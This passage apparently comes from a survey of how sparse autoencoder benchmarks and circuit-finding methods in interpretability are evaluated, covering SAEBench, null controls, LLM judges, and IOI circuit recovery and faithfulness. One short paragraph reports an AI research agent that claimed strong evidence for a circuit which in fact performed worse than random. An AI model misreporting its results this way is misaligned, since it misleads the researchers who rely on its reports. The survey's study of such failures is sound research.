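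where $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. If the change raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and the unbiased probe reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.

For TPP, the evaluator trains one probe for each of several professions and zeroes the $N$ latents that matter most to one probe. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the others, so it is high when different latents represent different professions. RAVEL tests for separation using the language model's own output. The evaluator copies some of the latents for "Tokyo" into "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

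Sparse probing, SCR and TPP all depend on linear probes, and a probe can succeed by using information that the network ignores. Automated interpretability depends on a language model's predictions. RAVEL is the only one of the five that checks the network's output, although the evaluator must also train a mask that selects which latents to copy.

When Karvonen and colleagues compared seven types of SAE, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight scores, including sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, despite slightly worse reconstruction. (A Matryoshka SAE learns nested dictionaries, so that the first latents can reconstruct the activations without the rest.) Three of those four named scores use linear probes, so their agreement could reflect a shared bias.

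### Checking the scores against known features

David Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, later tested its scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He used a synthetic model with 16,384 known features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation is the sum of the active features, typically about 34 of them. Many features form hierarchies, in which a child feature can be active only if its parent is, much as "dog" implies "animal".

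Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on these activations. Each had 4,096 latents, too few to cover every feature, as is probably also true of SAEs trained on real language models. Chanin also built a perfect SAE, whose latents were exactly the 4,096 most common features.

Knowing the features allows two measures of an SAE's true quality. The first is the average cosine similarity between paired decoder and feature directions. The second is how accurately each latent's activity matches a feature's. These can disagree because letting more latents be active at once tends to preserve the match in direction but makes latents active when they should not be. Chanin counted a score as successful if it tracked either measure. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the match in direction across the 35 trained SAEs. The settings are 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and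 500 for the other two.

| Score | Small setting | Medium setting | Large setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, mixed tasks | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP, features the SAE should cover | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAE to cover | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked SAE quality best. Its mixed tasks combine features that the SAE should cover with others that it should not, since a human concept may not correspond to a single feature. The score was less useful on easier tasks. When a probe with 16 latents had to detect one feature that the SAE should cover, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, so the score could not identify the better SAEs, even though their true match in direction ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

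TPP did not correlate with true quality at its usual setting of 10 latents. It tracked quality better on features that the SAE was too small to represent, where it should not have tracked quality at all.

SCR correlated well with quality at its usual setting, which is also 10 latents, but it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Random noise could explain a correlation near zero, like TPP's, but not one of −0.64. One possible reason is that a good SAE represents the unwanted cue with one or two latents, so zeroing hundreds more mainly destroys information the probe needs.

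Chanin also found that on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, both SCR and TPP fell at the 500-latent setting as the SAEs trained for longer. This counts against the scores only if longer training improves the latents as well as the reconstruction, so the synthetic results are a better reason for Chanin's advice to stop using them.

### Do the scores agree with one another?

Gemma-2-2B has no ground truth to compare with, so Chanin checked whether the scores ranked SAEs in the same order. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for four SAEs that differed greatly in design, and 0.08 for four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one training setting. Even versions of the same score could conflict, as sparse probing with one latent and with ten correlated at −0.4 on the Matryoshka SAEs.

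The scores' agreement on four very different SAEs does not establish that SAEBench can be trusted when the differences between SAEs are large. Two of the four had 50 active latents per input and the other two had 100, and Karvonen and colleagues note that many of the scores depend strongly on this number. The scores could therefore agree because they all depend on the number of active latents. The averages also include reconstruction measures and several versions of each score, which are not independent.

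The figure of 0.08 shows that a researcher who tests a small change to an SAE and reports one favourable score has little evidence of an improvement. It doesn't prove that the scores measure different things, since noisy scores cannot agree closely. When Chanin retrained the similar SAEs from three random starting points, a different SAE came first each time on several scores, including SCR and TPP at their usual settings. With only four SAEs to rank, swapping two can also change a correlation a lot.

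The most reliable alternative Chanin tested was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. It gave almost identical results in repeated runs on the same SAE and separated the very different SAEs well, but it had difficulty separating the similar ones.

### How far can we trust the synthetic model?

Chanin's synthetic activations are sums of a few fixed directions, which is also how SAEs and linear probes represent concepts. Sparse probing may therefore work better on them than on a real network, where some concepts may not be single directions. TPP and SCR did badly even though this structure suited them, so their poor results are harder to attribute to the synthetic data.

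Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) defend the synthetic model, which they introduced in *SynthSAEBench*, with a similar argument. If an SAE fails on data that fit its assumptions by construction, we can't expect it to succeed on a real language model. This argument makes failures on the synthetic data informative, but it does not show that successes will carry over.

They argue that the synthetic model is realistic because it reproduces known results from real models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs find the features best despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but find the features badly. But the corresponding results on real models are SAEBench scores, so part of the evidence that the synthetic model is realistic is its agreement with SAEBench. Chanin then used the synthetic model to test SAEBench. This circularity should make SAEBench's scores look better than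 they are, so it cannot explain the failures of SCR and TPP, but it does make the success of sparse probing less convincing.

The results also depend on the details of the synthetic data. Chanin made three altered versions, including one with features active half as often, and trained five SAEs on each. SCR's correlation with the true match in direction ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, which Chanin counts against SCR. The correlation for sparse probing varied just as much, from 0.00 to 1.00, but Chanin attributes the 0.00 to an irregular relation between true quality and the number of active latents, not to a fault in the score. Both ranges are imprecise because each correlation is based on only five SAEs.

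Chanin could not check the two scores that do not depend on probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL, against known features. Automated interpretability needs features whose meaning a language model can describe, which synthetic features lack, and RAVEL needs a language model whose answers can change, which the synthetic setup does not include.

### SAEs with random parts

A null control, an SAE that has learned little, can test these two scores when the true features are unknown. If it gets nearly the same score as a trained SAE, the score is weak evidence that the trained SAE found anything. Korznikov and colleagues made three such controls for both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The first kept the decoder directions at their random starting values while the encoder trained. The second kept the encoder random and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. The third let the decoder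 directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The controls scored surprisingly close to fully trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues report that the controls scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on RAVEL.

The strongest results generally came from the third control, which is less random than it sounds. Suppose a latent starts at a random direction $r$, perpendicular to the direction $f$ of a real feature. Training can move it to

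$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

which still meets the limit but now has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The latent would have learned a great deal.

The stricter controls did worse on some scores. With a completely fixed decoder, RAVEL scores were 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability. Sparse probing scores hardly changed. In one comparison, they were 0.70 for the trained SAE, 0.70 with a fixed decoder and 0.65 with a random encoder, where guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

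Chanin ran two other controls on an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One shuffled the decoder, so each latent was active at the same times as before but added another latent's direction. The other replaced all the weights with random ones but kept the number of active latents the same.

| Score | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
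| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Every score fell when all the weights were random, so these scores can distinguish a trained SAE from one that has learned nothing. But the random SAE still scored about 0.7 on sparse probing and automated interpretability. Someone who saw only those scores could mistake the random SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

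Shuffling the decoder did not change the sparse probing or automated interpretability scores, because both depend only on when latents are active. This helps explain why an SAE with a fixed random decoder can do well on sparse probing. It also means that if an SAE does well on both scores, their agreement is no evidence that its decoder directions are right. Anyone who wants to change the network's behaviour by adding a latent's direction needs a score that uses the decoder.

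SCR and TPP do well on these controls, although they did badly on the synthetic model. The results are compatible because telling a working SAE from a scrambled one is much easier than ranking 35 working ones.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They propose requiring new types of SAE to beat the controls by a clear margin, which would be stronger evidence that they had learned real features.

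### SAEs on random networks

An SAE can also be properly trained on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, the automated interpretability scores of SAEs from the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared.

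That control suggests the same explanation as for the probe that found sentiment in a random BERT, which is that a random network still represents different words differently. So an SAE can learn a latent that is active on one particular word, and a label such as "the word 'river'" will predict that latent's activity very well.

Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few distinct words. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

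Some evidence suggests that the usual scores do track quality. Heap and colleagues report that random versions of the smaller Pythia models had relatively low scores, and that Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap between trained and random single-layer networks. In another study, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in a trained chess-playing network than in a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be unusual because its useful concepts are often rare, as single words are, while a useful concept in chess can be common. They still consider the usual scores useful, but want researchers to report the result for a random network alongside them.

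### Language models as judges

Automated interpretability usually has three steps, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). A language model writes a label for a latent from examples that activate it, a language model acting as judge uses the label to make predictions about other examples, and the evaluator averages the results over many latents. In OpenAI's original version, called simulation, the judge predicts how active the latent is on every token. In Delphi, a cheaper system from the research group EleutherAI, the judge answers yes-or-no questions. It decides whether a passage activates the latent ("detection") or whether the marked words in a passage fit the label ("fuzzing").

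Testing a label by using it to predict a latent's activations is less circular than asking one model to approve another's work, because the recorded activations determine whether a prediction was right. But the same model often writes the label and makes the predictions, as in SAEBench and in *DLM-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to a different kind of language model. A vague label such as "formal tone" might then work only because the model interprets it the same way both times, and a person using it might predict much less accurately.

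*ScopeSAE* (2026) uses GPT-4o as a judge without testing the judge's predictions. GPT-4o reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly, describes what they have in common and scores the latent against a rubric. The paper validates these scores by comparing GPT-4o's annotations with those of people. Agreement shows that GPT-4o applies the rubric much as a person would. But if the annotators saw the same passages, they would also have missed anything that activates the latent more weakly.

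A judge could do well without using the label, even when recorded activations are the standard. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing results for an SAE on GPT-2 small. By Chen's reconstruction, the software had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages that activated the latent and 3.6 in passages that did not. Chen wrote a rule that counted the marks and ignored the label and the text. When given the number of marks in the non-activating passages, the rule reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating passages) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. A version that did not need that number scored 0.902 on 500 other latents, where the judges scored 0.844.

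The judges don't seem to have relied on this shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that the marks no longer helped identify the answer, the accuracy of the one original judge still available changed by only 0.001. The finding does not apply to SAEBench, which uses passages without marks, and Chen does not claim that published rankings of SAEs are wrong. But a score of 0.84 means little by itself if a rule that doesn't use the label can get 0.90.

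Chen proposes reporting the best such rule next to each score and repeating the test with the labels shuffled among latents. In a simulation test on passages without the positional clues, the correlation between one judge's predictions and the real activations was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The gap is good evidence that the judge was using the labels.

### How much do the scores depend on the procedure?

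van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much a latent's score changes when the evaluator changes something that should not matter. They varied the collection of texts, the random choice of examples, the model that writes the label and the wording of the label, using SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They then estimated the reliability of the scores.

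Detection was the most stable method overall. When the label was reworded, detection's reliability was 0.82 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus, but with a new random choice of examples it was only 0.18 and 0.07. With a reliability of 0.18, detection scores could correlate at no more than about 0.42 with any other measure of the same latents, even a perfect one. Fuzzing had a reliability of about 0.25 when only the wording changed, so its scores depended on the label's phrasing as well as its meaning. The ten best latents by detection or simulation on one draw of examples overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

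An average over many latents is much steadier. When Chanin repeated SAEBench's automated interpretability test five times on the same SAE, with 1,000 random latents each time, the average was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. By Chanin's calculation, a difference of more than 0.016 between two SAEs is unlikely to be noise. The average may therefore be precise enough to compare SAEs under one fixed procedure, even though individual scores are a poor guide to which latents to trust.

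Comparing scores from different papers is riskier. van der Ben and colleagues found that, for every method and both models, choices in the procedure accounted for more of the variance in scores than the type of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia, the choice of examples accounted for 59% and the type of SAE for less than 7%. These shares depend on what the researchers chose to vary. The three types of SAE they used may be about equally interpretable, while their text collections were as different as Wikipedia and computer code. Some latents should score differently on code because they respond only to code. But scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text, which is harder to explain this way.

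### Does a high score predict usefulness?

People want interpretable latents partly so they can steer a language model by adding a latent's direction to its activations. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored each SAE's interpretability with SAEBench. To score steering, they had a language model judge whether the output expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

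Kendall's τ between the two scores was 0.298, so about 65% of pairs of SAEs had the same order under both scores, compared with 50% expected by chance. τ was highest, at 0.54, among the SAEs with the fewest active latents. It was slightly negative in the two groups with the most active latents, though not clearly different from zero.

Part of the correlation between the scores may be an artifact, since both depend on a language model's judgment and apparently on the same labels. The scores can also legitimately differ, because the interpretability score tests whether a label describes what activates a latent, while the steering score depends on what the latent does to the output. For example, a latent that is active on descriptions of cakes might make the model write about birthdays when amplified. The label "cakes" would then correctly get a high interpretability score and a low steering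 score. *SAEExplainer* (2026) therefore grades labels both on how well they describe what activates the latent and on how well they reflect its effect on the model's output.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering by 52.52% on average over the best existing way of choosing latents, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer best. But in their outline of the method, they say this second correlation is between interpretability and the gain in steering. SAEs with high interpretability scores tended to steer better before the new selection, so they may have had less room to improve. A zero correlation with the gain does not rule out a positive correlation with final steering performance.

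In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs for image models in two ways. They first scored how well latents matched attributes that people had annotated in images. They then used pairs of synthetic images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, to check whether the matched latents switched on or off as expected. Of the scores they tried, only those from these two tests reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

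The two scores favoured different SAEs. Larger dictionaries tended to match the annotations better but respond less well to the edits. The edits are stronger evidence about what a latent detects, because in ordinary photographs a striped belly may always occur with a particular shape of beak, and a match with the annotations then can't show which of the two the latent detects. But Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as correspondence with human concepts, so a latent for something that the model uses and the annotators never named would add nothing to either score.

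## Does recovering a published circuit validate a circuit-finding method?

Human concepts are a doubtful standard for what a sparse autoencoder should find. Circuits seem to have a better standard, because researchers have worked out a few by hand and published them. Developers of a new circuit-finding method can run it on the same model and task and check whether it finds the same components. How strongly a match supports the method depends on how researchers found the published circuit.

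### How people found the IOI circuit

A common reference is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a store and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". They measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

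Their main tool was a form of activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on the original sentence and on an altered one, which here contained three unrelated names and so had no right answer. The experimenter then reruns the original with one component's output replaced by its value from the altered sentence. If the logit difference falls a lot, the component matters for the task. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output only along chosen routes to later components, which separates its direct effects from its indirect ones. They started with the heads that directly affect the output and worked backwards.

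Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads in seven groups. In outline, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. When they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with average values, 87% of the logit difference remained.

Some of Wang and colleagues' evidence did not come from patching. They calculated from the weights what a name mover head would write if it attended only to a given name, and that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also expected that a model that looks for repeated names would have trouble if "Mary" appeared twice as well. Adding a sentence about Mary raised how often "John" outscored "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding a sentence about John did not raise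 it. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

The published circuit also has known gaps. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, the effects differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original logit difference. The circuit also lists only attention heads and doesn't explain what GPT-2 small's twelve MLP layers do, which process each position in the text separately. The model could still do the task without any one of these layers except the first, but not without all the later ones, so it needs MLP layers for this task.

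### Recovery as a benchmark

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, which automates the search for circuits. It patches connections between components one at a time and deletes those that barely affect the output. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report that Conmy and colleagues, and Syed and colleagues in another 2023 paper, measured success by overlap with circuits that people had found by hand.

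Recent papers still use published circuits for validation. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *S³martCirc*, call the IOI circuit "ground truth" and argue that recovering much of it makes their method's other circuits more credible. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trains an agent to prune GPT-2 small down to a circuit. Khadka argues that recovering the published circuits shows the agent has captured the real mechanism, because people found those circuits without using the agent's reward. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates research by AI agents, includes ten replication tasks, each with a documented "ground-truth" circuit.

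This validation is partly circular. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit mainly by patching, and ACDC also uses patching. MechRL's reward comes from patching, and before the agent starts, a gradient-based approximation to patching reduces the model's roughly 32,000 connections to 3,000 candidates. If patching tends to miss some kind of component, the reference and the new method will probably both omit it, and their agreement will count as a success. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this concern. The only method that recovered about as much of the IOI circuit as theirs was plain activation patching, which one would expect to do well against a reference found mainly by patching.

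Recovering the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand is a fair test of whether a method can automate their work, just as comparison with exact Shapley values is a fair test of a fast estimator. It is also some evidence for the broader claim that the method finds the circuits a model actually uses, since the weights and the extra sentences independently supported parts of the published circuit, such as the name movers.

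But a large circuit can easily recover the published components. Khadka's circuit for predicting gendered pronouns contained all seven components that earlier work had named, but it kept 628 of the 3,000 candidate connections. If the 3,000 connections were divided equally among the 157 components that can send one, a random choice of 628 would miss any given component only about 1% of the time. The real shares are surely uneven, but recovery should at least be compared with that of a random circuit of the same size. Khadka used random circuits as a control for faithfulness, and they scored about zero.

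Language models can also recover a published result by remembering it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well, but so did the explanations from a version that could not choose its own experiments. The model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial cues.

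Haklay and colleagues also found that some published explanations may be wrong or incomplete. Earlier work on the language model Pythia-160M had described one attention head as attending to the previous word or word fragment. In 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to that position only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the reference explanation.

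Running the circuit can expose some failures without a reference circuit. *The Story is Not the Science* describes an agent that reported that the evidence strongly supported its IOI circuit. When the evaluators checked, the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than random.

### Attribution patching as an approximation

Patching every connection separately is slow, since GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Let $z$ be a component's activation on the original input, $z'$ its activation on the altered input, and $L$ a loss that rises as the model does worse. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

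$$L(z') - L(z) \approx (z' - z)^\top \nabla_z L(z).$$

The left side is what activation patching measures, and the right side needs only the two activations and a gradient. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this to a connection from component $u$ to component $v$:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection.

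Hanna and colleagues point out that attribution patching is essentially gradient times input with a baseline, so it has the same weakness. Suppose the output is $\min(2a, 1)$, with $a = 1$ on the original input and $a = 0$ on the altered one. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the slope at $a = 1$ is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Their variant, EAP-IG, follows integrated gradients and averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Here the average slope is 1, so the estimate matches the actual drop.

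Comparing these estimates with exact patching is a legitimate check, because patching defines what they are supposed to estimate. But the result depends on the measure of agreement. In tests on six tasks, EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the exact scores, and EAP's correlation was always lower. EAP's ranking of the connections was closer to the exact ranking according to Kendall's τ, but this mostly reflects the many connections that hardly matter. Among the top few dozen connections, EAP-IG generally matched exact patching better, and its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's.

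Even perfect agreement with patching would not show that patching finds every important component. Exact and approximate patching would both assign zero importance to each input of $\min(a+b, 1)$ when both inputs equal 1, as occlusion and the gradient do. Backup heads cause a similar problem in GPT-2 small. Patching a backup head alone has little effect while the name movers are working, so Wang and colleagues found these heads only after removing all the name movers together.

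An approximation may also do better than the scores it approximates. One of Hanna and colleagues' tasks was to complete phrases such as "diamonds, and other" with a category like "gems". A version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit, while circuits built from exact patching scores were less faithful. Hanna and colleagues warn that the faithful circuit may have left out heads that lower the model's performance, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement with patching as the final goal.

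### A faithful circuit with none of the published heads

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared six circuit-finding methods on the IOI task using their software, CircuitKIT. They measured faithfulness as

$$F(C) = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - y_{\text{altered}}}{y_{\text{original}} - y_{\text{altered}}},$$

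where $y$ is the logit difference for the circuit alone, for the full model on the altered input and for the full model on the original input. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model. For one version of the score, they replaced the signals outside the circuit with those from the altered input. For the other, they replaced them with zeros. They also counted how many of 15 published heads were among each method's 15 highest-ranked components.

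| Method | Faithfulness, signals from altered input | Faithfulness, zeros | Published heads found, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

The three EAP methods all use gradients to estimate the effects of patching, and they found more of the published heads than the other methods. CD-T instead splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the network, without using gradients or an altered input. It scored 0.89 and 1.00 on faithfulness without finding any of the published heads. Ranking the methods only by recovery would have put CD-T last, behind ACDC, which was much less faithful.

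CD-T's score of zero is less surprising given that it spent 12 of its 15 places on the model's 12 MLP layers, leaving room for only three heads. Three heads chosen at random from the model's 144 would include none of the 15 published ones about 72% of the time. CD-T could get no credit for the MLP layers because Wang and colleagues did not investigate them, so the published list contains none. Keeping every MLP layer is also reasonable for a task that the model cannot do without them, and it may explain much of CD-T's perfect score under zero ablation. Keeping all twelve MLP layers and choosing the heads at random would test this explanation.

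The overlap and faithfulness columns also seem to describe different sets of components. The overlap covers the top 15 components, but the circuits were probably larger, since another run of EAP-IG on the same model and task returned 46. CD-T's full circuit may therefore include published heads that it ranked below the top 15.

ACDC's poor result is partly due to the set-up. Seth and colleagues attribute it to forcing ACDC's output, a set of connections of variable size, into a fixed number of components. Recovery rates from different papers are also hard to compare because the reference circuit varies. Wang and colleagues list 26 heads, Seth and colleagues use 15, and Haklay and colleagues use 18, apparently because they leave out the eight backup heads.

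### High overlap, low faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues found the opposite combination in the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the published IOI components, which had a faithfulness of 0%. They repeated the test on Greater-Than, a task where the model should complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with an ending above 41. The equivalent circuit was 51% faithful.

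A circuit can have nearly the right components and still fail because it lacks a crucial connection. EAP long failed to find a working circuit for matching verbs to their subjects, partly because it omitted the connection from the input to the first MLP layer. Counting shared components gives this connection no special weight.

Hanna and colleagues also tested whether the overlap between two tasks' circuits predicts if one task's circuit will work on the other task. It generally did, with a correlation of 0.86, but much of that correlation came from pairs with very high or very low overlap. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a category had a moderate overlap of 0.58. The category circuit was 61% faithful on the country task, while the country circuit was only 20% faithful on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted this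 difference.

### Several circuits for one mechanism

Low overlap between two circuits doesn't necessarily mean that one of them is wrong. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC on a task in which a language model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again and has to continue with D. The researchers varied only how common the words or word fragments were. They ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models in each of five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control), which produced 75 circuits.

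The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare items were larger, but these differences don't necessarily mean that the models copy rare and common items in different ways. Connections specific to one band also helped on the others, and a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits that did the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC samples from a set of interchangeable circuits, though they could not have detected very small differences between bands, or differences at a finer level than connections between components.

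They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, then removed components to confirm that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. Their tests showed that the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as structure.

If many circuits can do the same job, a method that finds half of the published circuit's heads may have found a different circuit that also does it. Wang and colleagues had already seen a mild version of this problem, since a smaller IOI circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one. Testing whether a new circuit and the published one are interchangeable on new inputs would be more informative. This test would still depend on patching, because it involves replacing activations.

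It would also have to keep only the connections the method selected. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which could make a poor circuit look as accurate as a good one.

### Do faithfulness scores pick the better circuit?

Since overlap is unreliable, researchers might rely on faithfulness alone. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two equally large circuits also better reproduces the model's answers. Their main faithfulness score $F$ compares the model's and the circuit's full probability distributions over the next output. Their behavioural standard $Q$ is usually the share of the model's answers that the circuit reproduces on separate prompts, but for Greater-Than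 it is the share of answers that are correct. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher $F$ has the lower $Q$.

The table gives results for circuits that four automated methods found on four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than. Edge-SP uses optimisation to learn which connections to keep. In the first two numeric columns, $F$ uses resampling, which replaces the signals outside the circuit with those from other prompts. In the last two, it replaces them with zeros. The loss is the average difference in $Q$, in percentage points, between the two circuits in a misranked pair.

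| Method | Misranked, resampling | Loss | Misranked, zeros | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

With resampling, misranking was fairly common, but the losses were small. The choice of replacement mattered much more in an experiment that used no circuit-finding method, in which Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping some connections in the published Greater-Than circuit for others. With resampling, 4.4% of pairs were misranked, at an average loss of 1.2 points. With zeros, 53.4% were misranked, at an average loss of 25.5 points, although the circuits and their $Q$ values were the same.

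These figures depend on $Q$, which also uses resampling. To find out what a circuit answers, Geng and colleagues must replace everything outside it, and they always use signals from other prompts. $Q$ is therefore another faithfulness score, though it counts matching answers instead of comparing probabilities.

When $F$ also uses resampling, some misranking comes from the difference between the two scoring rules. Suppose the model gives two names probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. One circuit gives 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives 0.99 and 0.01. The first has the higher $F$ because it is much closer to the model's probabilities, but the second has the higher $Q$ because only it gives the model's answer. The second circuit isn't clearly the better account of the model. The rates of 13.2% to 24.4% therefore show that two reasonable scores often disagree about similar circuits, but they don't show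 that faithfulness scores choose the wrong one.

When $F$ uses zeros, the two scores also differ in their replacement values, so we would expect them to disagree more. If Geng and colleagues had used zeros for $Q$, resampling might have seemed to be the method that misranks circuits. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% is good evidence that the choice of replacement can change which circuit scores higher, but it doesn't show by itself that resampling ranks circuits correctly.

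Hanna and colleagues cite another reason to distrust zeros from Chan and colleagues, who advise against them because they can lie outside the range of a component's normal activations and break a model even when the component is unimportant. Geng and colleagues also tested InterpBench models, small transformers whose true circuits are known. In one model, zeros gave 72% of the altered circuits a higher $F$ than the true circuit, even though their $Q$ was 61 points lower on average. Because the true circuit is known, there is reason to reject the ranking by $F$ without relying on $Q$.

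Geng and colleagues think that replacing signals outside the circuit disturbs the components inside it, which normally receive some of those signals as input. They tested this on 100 misranked pairs by restoring some of the model's original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases they found a restoration that reversed the ranking and also worked on new prompts. This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and with that many attempts they might have reversed some correct rankings too. They also acknowledge that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself.

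Using several faithfulness scores does not solve the problem. Geng and colleagues calculated two other scores from the same runs, one based on raw scores and one on probabilities. All three faithfulness scores favoured the circuit with the lower $Q$ in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between circuits that the automated methods found on the four tasks. The three scores are far from independent because they all measure the same circuits under the same replacements.

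Published circuits vary greatly in how many of the model's answers they reproduce. The IOI circuit reproduced 99%, but a published circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions reproduced only 34%. Circuits from ACDC and Edge-SP averaged 36% and 37% on that task. A method that recovered the published Python circuit exactly would get a perfect recovery score, even though the circuit reproduces about a third of the model's answers.

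## How can written descriptions of activations be checked?

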